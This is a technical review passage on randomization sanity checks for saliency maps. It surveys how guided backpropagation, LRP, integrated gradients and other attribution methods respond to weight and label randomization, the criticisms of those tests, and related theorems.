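"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" gives integrated gradients attributions for a linear model that are half the correct size, because it integrates w·α along the path instead of w. The halved attributions violate completeness, the requirement that attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. For f(x) = 2x1 + 3x2 at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the output rises by 5 and the correct attributions are 2 and 3. The printed formula gives 1 and 1.5, which add up to only 2.5. The error doesn't affect the paper's argument, since halving every attribution changes neither the ranks nor the look of the map. With random weights, the gradient map is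 still white noise and the integrated gradients map is still a noisy copy of the input.

### Maps that resemble an edge detector

An edge detector, a classical image-processing tool, highlights places where the brightness changes sharply. It uses no model or training data, so it would fail both tests. Yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. Objects have outlines, so an edge detector also highlights the bird in a picture of a bird. Adebayo and colleagues warn that confirmation bias can lead a viewer to mistake the edges of the right object for the reason behind the prediction.

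They also set everything in an image except its edges to zero and computed the maps again. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like those of the full image.

To explain where the edges come from, Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single convolutional layer. It slides one 3 × 3 grid of weights w over a grayscale image, applies a ReLU at every position, and adds up the results:

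S(x) = Σ_ij max(0, (w ∗ x)_ij)

where ∗ stands for the sliding weighted sum. Let a_ij be 1 if the neuron at position (i, j) is active and 0 if not. Away from the border of the image, the gradient is

∂S/∂x_ij = Σ_m Σ_n a_(i+m, j+n) · w_mn, with m and n running over −1, 0 and 1

Pixel brightness affects this sum only by determining which of the nine neurons around a pixel are active. In a uniform region, the neurons are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some neurons switch on or off, so the gradient differs from that of the surrounding area.

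A single row of pixels can illustrate this. Each neuron computes twice its own pixel, plus the pixel to its left, minus twice the pixel to its right. The pixels have a brightness of 1 up to the fourth and 3 from the fifth onward, and the row continues in both directions beyond the table.

| Pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total before the ReLU | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
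| Gradient | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Only the neuron at the fourth pixel is inactive. The gradient is 1 on both sides of the edge and differs only at the three pixels that feed into that neuron. Other random weights would give different numbers, but the gradient would often still change near the edge, so two untrained networks can both produce a map of the edges. If all the weights were positive, however, every neuron would be active and the map would be uniform.

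Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the convolutional structure, rather than anything learned, produces the edges in this network, and suggest that a similar principle may apply to deeper ones. But the derivation is about the ordinary gradient, which passed the tests on deep networks, so it doesn't explain why guided backpropagation kept the edges there while the gradient lost them.

### Results on newer networks

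The weight test has since become a standard check. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, lists it as a test of whether an explanation reflects what the model has learned, and describes versions that randomize the weights from the top layer down, from the bottom layer up, or all at once.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) ran the test on two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using 565 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average absolute rank correlation between each method's maps before and after randomization.

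| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.02 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 0.26 | constant map | 0.25 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.08 | constant map | 0.13 |

The order broadly agrees with the 2018 results. The gradient and Grad-CAM score near zero almost everywhere, while integrated gradients and LRP keep some of their original ranking. The randomization was not quite complete, because the normalization layers kept their trained values, as did the part of the transformer that computes queries, keys and values. The paper notes that a score near zero shows that a method is sensitive to the weights but does not imply that it is faithful.

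SmoothGrad did worse in *FedXCrop* (2026), which tested a network that detects crop diseases on 40 pictures of apple leaves. After the final classifier and the last block of features were randomized, SmoothGrad's maps still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals. The correlation fell to 0.32 only when the next blocks were randomized too, and was 0.26 for a fully random network. Grad-CAM's correlation was already down to 0.39 when only the classifier was random. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test, so it advises caution about the method's good scores for locating diseased spots. The test is useful here because a map that follows the visible structure of a leaf could highlight a spot that the network didn't use.

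Integrated gradients passed the test on a weather model that represents the atmosphere as a network of connected points. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) randomized all the model's weights with five different seeds, then compared the trained and random models' explanations with each other and with the input. The comparison with the input directly addresses the problem with multiplying by the input, since a method that merely copies the input will give maps that resemble it for both models. The results were stable for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for the 50 with the largest errors. Gradient times input did about as well, and the paper recommends it as a fast alternative.

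There is no agreed threshold for passing the test. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), who designed a transformer that produces its own saliency maps (*Disentangling Visual Transformers*), regard correlations below 0.5 after randomization as low enough. By that standard, every method in the table above would pass, including the ε-rule at 0.34.

Researchers also use random networks as a control for other kinds of explanation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activations into many separate patterns that people or other models then try to describe. In many settings, standard quality scores for these patterns were similar whether the language model was trained or random. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely including random networks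 in such evaluations.

### Object detectors

An object detector returns a class and a box for each object it finds in an image, so a saliency method can explain either the class or one of the box's four coordinates. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) ran both randomization tests on such networks, using guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad's averaging.

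The weight test used three detectors trained on photographs of everyday objects: Faster R-CNN, SSD and the more recent EfficientDet-D0. The researchers measured SSIM and also scored the maps by eye on 15 images. A combination of detector and method lost points if the randomized detector's map looked like the output of an edge detector, highlighted only the object in question, or contained artifacts such as a checkerboard pattern. It gained points if the map spread over several objects or changed in texture or intensity. The highest possible score was 7.

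| Detector | Guided backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. The scores do vary more between the rows than between the columns, but the paper attributes the perfect score for guided backpropagation to the lack of ReLUs in EfficientDet-D0. Without ReLUs, guided backpropagation is the same as the ordinary gradient, which had already passed in 2018. Faster R-CNN scored low because its randomized maps contained a checkerboard pattern, which raised the SSIM, since one grid resembles another even if it has shifted.

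The scoring is subjective, and some of the criteria concern the quality of a map more than whether it changed. The paper also contradicts itself. According to its results section, all the methods pass the weight test, but according to its conclusion, SSD's explanations are insensitive to the weights and only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. Yet the paper reports a label test only for a version of SSD. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained this version on sonar images of marine debris, once with correct labels and once with random classes and noise added to the boxes. None of the methods failed this test, although for some objects the maps differed only in intensity and texture.

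The study is therefore stronger evidence for the need to repeat the test for each combination of network and method than for the claim that newer detectors are easier to explain.

### Dependence plots and permutation importance

Partial dependence plots and permutation importance use only a network's outputs. Molnar, whose dissertation is about such methods, notes that they work the same way on a neural network as on a decision tree. These methods can't fail as guided backpropagation did, by passing a signal through a network while ignoring most of what it learned. Their explanations can change only if the network's outputs change at the inputs they use, and normally will change when those outputs do.

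The network g(x1, x2) = max(0, 2x1 − 1) illustrates this. Suppose randomization swaps its two weights, which gives max(0, 2x2 − 1). On data where x1 and x2 are always equal, the predictions stay the same. But the partial dependence curve for x1 becomes flat, and the permutation importance of 0.208 moves from x1 to x2. Both results change because both methods also run the network on inputs where x1 and x2 differ. If randomization instead flips the sign of the output, the curve for x1 turns upside down and its permutation importance becomes −0.208, because the predictions are so wrong that shuffling x1 improves them.

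These methods are therefore almost guaranteed to pass the weight test, so passing it is little evidence of their quality. For example, a curve based entirely on extrapolation would still change when the weights did. In practice, the test would mostly catch software errors, such as a program that explains the wrong model or reuses old predictions.

A failed randomization test would also be hard to interpret. In Goldstein and colleagues' example, opposite slopes canceled out and left the partial dependence plot nearly flat. A network whose weights are all zero also gives a flat plot, so the two plots would nearly match even though the method used both networks' outputs correctly.

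Methods that use only a network's outputs can also add a pattern of their own. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) gives this as a reason to run the weight test on them anyway. In *Playing the network backward*, for example, LIME and Kernel SHAP maps for VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 kept a HOG similarity of about 0.86 after randomization, although their rank correlations were low. Both methods first divide the image into patches that follow its visible edges, so the patch outlines don't depend on the network. On ResNet-50, the randomized network's output no longer depended on the patches, and the maps were constant.

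Some similarity can also come from the part of the network that is still trained. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) randomized only the last layer of a network. Removing one feature at a time gave explanations that kept a rank correlation of 0.49 with the originals, compared with 0.30 for the gradient and for integrated gradients and 0.11 for SHAP. The new last layer still received everything the earlier layers had learned to detect, so its outputs probably remained sensitive to many of the same features. Removing one feature at a time uses only the network's outputs, but a simple ranking by this test would treat it as the least faithful method because its correlation was the highest.

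The label test is more informative for permutation importance, because the score compares predictions with labels. The result depends on which rows are shuffled. *Feature Importance*, a textbook chapter, describes what amounts to a label test on a support vector machine rather than a neural network. The model was trained on 200 rows with 50 random features and a target unrelated to any of them. Its average error was 0.29 on the training rows and 0.82 on new ones. Always predicting the mean would have given an error of 0.78 on the new rows. Shuffling a feature in the training rows breaks patterns the model memorized, so the error rises. Those patterns don't exist in new rows, so the importance there should be about zero.

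Dankers concludes in *PFI* that training rows show which features the model has learned to use, while held-out rows show which of them help it predict new cases. On simulated data, overfitting a boosted tree model greatly widened the range of the importance scores on the training rows but hardly changed them on the test rows. A high score on training rows after the labels have been shuffled is therefore not a sign of a faulty method, because the model does depend on the feature, even though the feature is useless for predicting new cases.

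Statisticians use the same procedure to judge the features instead of the method. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* describes shuffling the outcome many times, training a new forest each time, and recording every feature's importance. These scores show how important a feature can look by chance, and the analyst keeps only features whose original score is higher than in all the shuffled runs. A quicker version needs fewer runs because it fits a normal distribution to the chance scores and calculates a p-value from it. Shuffling the outcome leaves the correlations among the features intact, so the chance scores reflect them. For a neural network, the main obstacle is the computation needed to retrain it for every shuffle.

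## What a failed randomization test shows

Guided backpropagation failed the weight randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues, and integrated gradients gave mixed results. A saliency method can fail the test because it ignores most of the network, or because of how researchers compare the maps or which layers they randomize. Critics have raised four main objections to the test, but two mathematical analyses show that some methods do lose most of what the network has learned.

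### Lost signs and shared black pixels

The first objection came before the best-known version of the test. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in a short workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that trained and random networks give similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that, for integrated gradients, this result came from taking absolute values and including pixels that the method always scores as zero.

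These are the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST digit. As the previous section showed, that is enough to raise the correlation between unrelated maps to about 0.98. In general, if a share z of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other pixels have unrelated positive scores, the correlation is about

3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

which is already 0.86 if only half the pixels are black.

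Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 digits. When they kept the signs, the correlation between the maps from the trained and randomized networks fell to 0.0. When they took absolute values and counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation dropped as soon as they randomized the output layer and then stayed at about 0.4. The remaining similarity came from multiplying by the input, because two products of the same digit with unrelated random numbers have an average correlation of 0.424. By this measure, the two networks' maps were no more alike than expected by chance.

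*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani et al., 2021) measured the effect of this multiplication by leaving it out. On an Inception network, integrated gradients without the factor (x_i − x′_i) produced maps that soon looked random as the layers were randomized, and their SSIM with the original map was about half that of the full version. However, without the factor the attributions no longer add up to the change in output. On BERT, a language model trained here to tell positive from negative sentences, both versions passed, with a median cosine similarity near zero. A token's score is a sum over the many numbers in its embedding, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues think the effects of the multiplication mostly cancel in that sum. They averaged over only ten images and ten texts, but the contrast suggests that integrated gradients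 fail the test on images because of the images' own structure.

The best reply is that people look at the maps, not the correlations. If software displays absolute values, a viewer sees the same digit whichever network produced the map. Sundararajan and Taly accept that the display needs more work and claim only that the test didn't show integrated gradients to be untrustworthy. Their objection also doesn't explain why guided backpropagation fails the test, since that method doesn't multiply by the input.

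### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a good method could fail the randomization test because the task is too simple. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a correct map for a random network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else in the picture for the network to respond to.

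They express this as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The model M and the image X both affect the saliency map S, and the task T affects both M and X, because it determines what the model learns and which images people test it on. The model and the map are therefore connected directly, by M → S, and also indirectly, by M ← T → X → S. To isolate the direct effect, one compares the maps within each task and then averages over the tasks:

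Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · P(T = t | X = x)

where M_t is a model trained on task t and M′ is a random one. The original experiments correspond to using only ordinary tasks such as naming the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld added three artificial tasks:

- In the half-digit task, they deleted the bottom half of a random half of the MNIST pictures and trained a network to detect the deletion. For a complete digit, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one.
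- In the second task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. Each network's map highlighted the object it had learned to name.
- In the paired-image task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the photograph that belonged to one group of five classes, which included espresso. After training, a ResNet-18 network was right about 77% of the time. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, whereas those of a random network highlighted both photographs.

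Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed on all three tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other and may be too weak to tell methods apart.

The experiments do show that guided backpropagation depends on something the network has learned. But the evidence consists of example pictures, and a single artificial task can make Λ nonzero even if the maps never change on the task a user cares about. None of the tasks involved maps of two classes that the same network could recognize in the same picture. A method that highlighted everything the network had not learned to ignore, whatever the class, could pass all three tasks.

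### Noise gets the best scores

Many researchers use the test to rank methods, on the assumption that a bigger change in the map is better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that this rewards noise. For a patch of two maps A and B, SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_A·μ_B + C1)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C1) · (2σ_AB + C2)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C2)

where μ_A and μ_B are the average scores in the patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, σ_AB is their covariance, and C1 and C2 are small constants. Binder and colleagues proved that if the averages are fixed and the covariance is not negative, the expected SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. It is then at most

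C2/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C2)

Suppose both patches have a variance of 0.05 and C2 is 0.0009. Two maps of pure noise then have an SSIM of at most 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.009, where 0 is the best possible score. If a method's maps before and after randomization still have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the network still responds to some of the same things, their covariance is 0.025. With equal averages, their SSIM is 0.0509/0.1009, or about 0.50. The noise therefore gets a much better score than the method, even though it explains nothing about the network.

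Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps, so changing the measure doesn't solve the problem. The problem matters in practice because the gradients of deep ReLU networks behave much like noise. This may partly explain why the gradient did so well in the original experiments.

A map can also change because the calculation becomes less accurate. After Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomized more of the Inception network than its output layer, integrated gradients attributions predicted changes in the network's output far less accurately than before. They suspect that the random network was less smooth, so the usual number of steps no longer approximated the integral well.

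This objection casts more doubt on the rankings than on the failures. Noise makes two maps less alike, so it can help a bad method pass the test, but it can't explain why the maps from guided backpropagation stayed so similar.

### Randomizing from the top

In the original test, randomization starts at the output and works down. Binder and colleagues argue that this leaves much of the network's response intact, so even a faithful explanation should change only partly. They write the network as

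f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and g for the randomized layers above. If φ ignores a pixel, the whole network ignores it whatever g is, and a faithful method should give it a score of zero both before and after randomization. In one experiment, they kept the lower layers of VGG-16, randomized everything above layer 12 and computed LRP maps. A lake and a lawn stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and a golf ball continued to stand out.

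Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives n_L large activations and n_S small ones, and each large activation is at least K times any small one. If the large ones add up to a positive contribution, the chance that the small ones contribute more is at most

1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(n_L/n_S))

With 10 large activations, 40 small ones and K = 10, this is about 6%. The proof covers only a single neuron, but Binder and colleagues saw the same tendency in whole networks.

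Skip connections, which carry a layer's input unchanged past it and add it to the output, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones. The LRP map barely changed, because most of it came through the skip connection. A method whose map had changed completely would have been less faithful to the network.

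This is a convincing defense when the output barely changes, but randomizing the top of a network usually destroys its predictions. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 fell to chance after they randomized just one layer, whether they started from the top or the bottom. Such a network may still respond to the same parts of the image, so a map of what it responds to can reasonably stay similar, but a map meant to show why the score for "cat" is high should change.

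Binder and colleagues also show that the test contradicts a different measure of faithfulness. They blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested three networks. The predicted probability fell faster for guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP than for the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. They acknowledge that this measure is imperfect too, because the altered images are partly implausible. The two results are also compatible, because if a map highlights whatever activates many neurons, blurring those regions will disrupt almost any prediction, even if the map would look the same for every class.

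### Guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed mathematically why guided backpropagation can ignore the class. They analyzed a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, all with random weights. If w_i are the filters, y_j the patches of the image and V_ij the output weights for one class, its score is

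S(x) = Σ_i Σ_j V_ij · max(0, w_i·y_j)

Guided backpropagation keeps only the neurons that are active and have a positive output weight. For patch j, it returns

Σ_i max(0, V_ij) · w_i · [w_i·y_j > 0]

where the bracket is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. The active filters all point to the same side as the patch, and random filters are spread evenly around it, so their sum points almost exactly along the patch. Putting the patches back together gives the original image.

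We can see this with a patch of just two pixels, y = (2, 1). Take eight filters of length 1, spaced 45° apart starting from (1, 0), and connect two neurons to each, one with an output weight of 1 and the other with −1. The two neurons in every pair cancel, so the network returns zero for every input and its gradient is (0, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the negative neurons and adds up the four active filters:

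(1, 0) + (0.71, 0.71) + (0, 1) + (0.71, −0.71) ≈ (2.41, 1)

This points in nearly the same direction as the patch. The map largely reproduces the input even though the output doesn't depend on the input.

The copy is good only if the layer has enough filters for the size of the patch, so the effect depends on convolutional layers. Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 filters are enough to reconstruct a 3 × 3 color patch with an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each neuron takes the whole image as input, and even 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse copy than a convolutional layer with 64 filters. DeconvNet produces noise in the simple network but behaves like guided backpropagation once the network has max pooling.

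A trained network reconstructs only part of the image. Its first filters respond to edges and later ones to more complex patterns, so patches without those patterns are left out. This explains why the maps look so clean. It may also explain Yona and Greenfeld's results, since a network trained to ignore the baboon can learn to filter it out as the image passes through the layers. But the class has very little effect on which parts are reconstructed. For each of 10,000 photographs, Nie and colleagues chose two random classes and mapped VGG-16's response to each. The two maps differed far less with guided backpropagation and DeconvNet than with the gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed.

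The large changes in the gradient map don't prove that it is faithful, because noise would change as well. The near-identical maps for different classes are much harder to defend, because they come from the same trained network and objections about random weights and partly randomized layers don't apply.

Nie and colleagues also loaded trained weights into VGG-16's convolutional layers and left the fully connected layers random. Guided backpropagation then gave almost the same map as for the fully trained network. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer made the map blurry, so the early layers do affect it, contrary to what Adebayo and colleagues originally found. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traced the discrepancy to a bug in the 2018 code that kept the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the test reached the early layers.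 The claim that these maps stay the same when the whole network is randomized is therefore unreliable, but the result for the later layers still holds.

### Why some backward passes forget the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in a wider group of methods. Their proof concerns the z⁺-rule, a version of LRP that passes relevance back only along positive contributions. Deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, two related methods, also use it. The argument has four steps:

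1. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. The map is therefore the result of a long chain of such multiplications.
2. Multiplying by one of these matrices mixes its columns in nonnegative proportions, so the result always lies in the cone between the columns.
3. Each further matrix makes the cone narrower. Under mild conditions, the whole product approaches a matrix of rank one, C = c·γᵀ, whose columns all point in the direction c.
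4. For any starting relevance v, the result is C·v = (γ·v)·c. The later layers can change only the number γ·v, which scales the map or flips its sign, and the scale disappears when software adjusts the map's brightness for display.

Suppose every layer sends 60% of a neuron's relevance to the matching neuron below and 40% to its neighbor. The table tracks two signals that start out completely different, as the signals for two classes might.

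| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the signals are nearly the same. Negative entries in the matrix can prevent this. For example, a matrix with columns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) only rotates the two signals, so they stay at right angles after any number of layers.

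Sixt and colleagues checked this on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two different random vectors and propagated both back to the image. For most of the methods that alter the backward pass, the two resulting signals had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Their maps for the correct class and a random class also had a structural similarity (SSIM) very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the z⁺-rule gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

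DeepLIFT was an exception, because its rule lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicted. The basic LRP rule, which keeps negative contributions, also avoided convergence, because it equals gradient times input in these networks. So whether LRP has this problem depends on the rule used. Methods that use the true gradient, such as integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, don't have it, and neither do Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and SHAP, though all of these may have other faults.

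A popular compromise uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and a rule that favors positive contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this made the maps sensitive to the later layers, but only in how brightly they highlighted each region. The detail within a region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, whose only fully connected layer is the last one, the compromise didn't solve the problem.

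Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed these failures because pictures in standard image collections usually show only one object. The failures may be harmless for some purposes. For example, the simple patterns that early layers detect may be enough to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan.

The rank-one argument doesn't cover guided backpropagation, whose extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers one explanation for both guided backpropagation and the methods the rank-one argument does cover. All these methods discard negative terms, leaving a sum of the weights of active neurons, which points toward the input. Random weights are spread evenly in all directions, so the sum still points toward the input after a layer is randomized. Deleting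 weights should disturb this alignment, and when Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the top layers of VGG-16 to zero, the maps lost much of their content.

They present this as evidence against the rank-one argument, under which no change to the top layers should matter. But Sixt and colleagues had already noted that convolutional layers converge more slowly across an image than within each location, so deleting connections could still remove whole regions from the map. In a second experiment, which challenges Binder and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues computed one map from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations and another from only the smallest 10% of its nonzero activations. For the higher layers, the two maps were the same, so large activations can't be the whole reason that maps survive randomization.

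Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show the information a network takes from the image rather than a score for each pixel. This claim is more modest than the usual one about saliency maps, and it fits the evidence better.

### Repaired tests

Hedström and colleagues proposed two new versions of the test. The first reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It adds random noise to the image N times, averages the resulting maps for each network, and only then compares them:

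q = ρ( (1/N) Σ_i e_i , (1/N) Σ_i ê_i )

where e_i and ê_i are the maps of the i-th noisy copy for the original and randomized networks, and ρ is a similarity measure, in their case SSIM. They recommend N = 50, which makes the test about 50 times as expensive.

On ImageNet photographs, smoothing made the gradient and SmoothGrad look considerably worse but hardly affected guided backpropagation or the z⁺-rule. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounts for some of the original differences, but most of the gap remains. A drawback of the smoothed test is that if a method's maps are noisy in normal use, averaging the noise away first tests a better version of the method than the one people use.

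The second version doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attributions of a map into 100 bins by value and computes the entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the bins:

H(e) = −Σ_b p_b · log p_b

where p_b is the share of pixels in bin b. The score is the relative increase after randomizing the whole network:

q = (H(ê) − H(e)) / H(e)

The idea is that a random network's predictions are less certain, so a faithful map of them should be less orderly. If 90% of the pixels fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomization makes the split even, the entropy rises to 0.69 and q is about 1.1.

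However, entropy does not depend on where the pixels are. Suppose randomization swaps the two weights, 2 and 0, of the network g(x1, x2) = max(0, 2x1 − 1). The integrated gradients at (1, 1) change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), as they should, but the entropy stays the same and q is 0. The entropy test can therefore give a faithful method the same score as a method that does not depend on the network.

The entropy test ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the usual order, and no method ranked first on every dataset and network. Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests by checking whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. Out of a perfect score of 1, the original test scored 0.52 to 0.69, the smoothed test 0.53 to 0.69, and the entropy test 0.55 to 0.74. The smoothed and entropy tests usually scored higher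 than the original, but often by less than the margin of error.

All the methods did better when randomization started from the bottom layer, and the differences between them shrank. Guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule also improved, as the theory predicts, since both depend on the early layers. The explanations from every method Hedström and colleagues tested changed at least somewhat, so in their view all the methods pass if the test is simply pass or fail.

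### How researchers use the test now

Recent papers still differ in how much they conclude from the result. *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains the forecasts of a weather model called Aurora, is among the more careful. Its maps faded as the randomization moved from the output toward the input and collapsed once it reached the input layers. The paper describes passing the test as necessary but not enough to establish scientific validity. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) used the test to check whether edges alone could explain its maps, which look like the output of an edge detector. It randomized a whole network and compared the maps from before and after for 100 photographs. The selected regions had an overlap of only 0.042 (the shared area divided by the combined area), so edges alone can't explain the maps.

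By contrast, *P-TAME* (2025) uses a sharp drop in SSIM on ResNet-50 to show that its method is highly sensitive to the network and passes the randomization test. The drop is good evidence that the maps depend on the network, but its size doesn't measure how faithful they are.

Whether a method passes the test can still depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, by randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16. The rank correlation between the maps before and after randomization was about 1.00 and the HOG similarity about 0.99, but the SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. A reader who saw only the SSIM might think the maps had changed a great deal, although the pixels were still ranked in almost exactly the same order.

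*GNN-VIEW* also compares the random models' maps with one another, a control that would help other studies. These maps resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's map. The comparison shows how much similarity comes from the input and the architecture alone, which reduces the need for an arbitrary threshold.

### What passing and failing establish

A failure is serious if the maps stay nearly the same after randomization has changed the predictions, and if the trained network also gives nearly the same map for different classes. Guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule fail in both ways on VGG-16, and there is a mathematical explanation. Their maps can't explain why the network chose one class over another, though they may still show which parts of the image it responds to. In a photograph of a single object, a viewer could easily confuse these two kinds of information.

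The evidence against integrated gradients is much weaker. Their apparent failure largely disappears when the maps keep the signs of the attributions, so the problem is mainly with displaying absolute values. If randomizing a single layer with a skip connection around it hardly changes the network's output, a high similarity between the maps before and after is not a failure.

Passing a randomization test shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way, and a better score is not evidence of a better method. Hedström and colleagues included random attributions as a control. These should have ranked last every time, but LRP's ε-rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes ranked below them, even under the entropy test.

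## Theorems on what attributions can reveal

Some methods that alter the backward pass lose most of what a network has learned. Integrated gradients and SHAP avoid this problem, but several theorems show that even perfectly computed attributions can leave basic questions about the model unanswered, such as whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

### Completeness against local sensitivity

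A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its inputs fall into regions, and within each region the output is w·x + b for fixed weights w and a constant b. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider two properties that people expect of a saliency map. Weak dependence requires the map to stay the same throughout a region, because the network responds to changes in the same way everywhere in it. The gradient has this property. Completeness, which they define broadly, requires that the output, or its difference from the output at a baseline, can be calculated from the maps and the inputs.

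"Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization" proves that no saliency map can have both completeness and weak dependence in general. Completeness means that the network's output can be computed from the map and the input. Weak dependence means that, in a piecewise-linear network, the map depends on the input only through the linear region the input lies in. With d features, a region's formula has d weights and one constant, but the map has only d numbers. Some regions with different formulas must therefore share a map, and we can't tell from the map which formula produced the output. For example, 2x + 1 and 2x + 5 both have a gradient of 2, but at x = 1 they return 3 and 7. The counting argument requires the map to vary continuously with the weights, since one number could otherwise encode two by interleaving their digits, though no practical method does this. The conflict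 disappears if the network has no biases, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

Integrated gradients are complete, so they have to give up weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x1 + 3x2 when both features are at most 1, and 3x1 + x2 when both are above 1. Their function drops to zero everywhere else, which no ReLU network can do, but the network

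x1 + 2·max(0, x1 − 1) + 3x2 − 2·max(0, x2 − 1)

agrees with it in both regions and gives the same attributions. With (0, 0) as the baseline, they are:

| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

At all three inputs, the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2, but integrated gradients rank x2 first at one input, tie the features at another and rank x1 first at the third. Srinivas and Fleuret call the first two results counterintuitive, but these results correctly describe how the output rose from its baseline value. For example, x2 contributed more than x1 along the path from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5). The gradient instead describes how the output would respond to a small further change in each feature.

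Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to give the biases scores too. In a ReLU network, the output always equals

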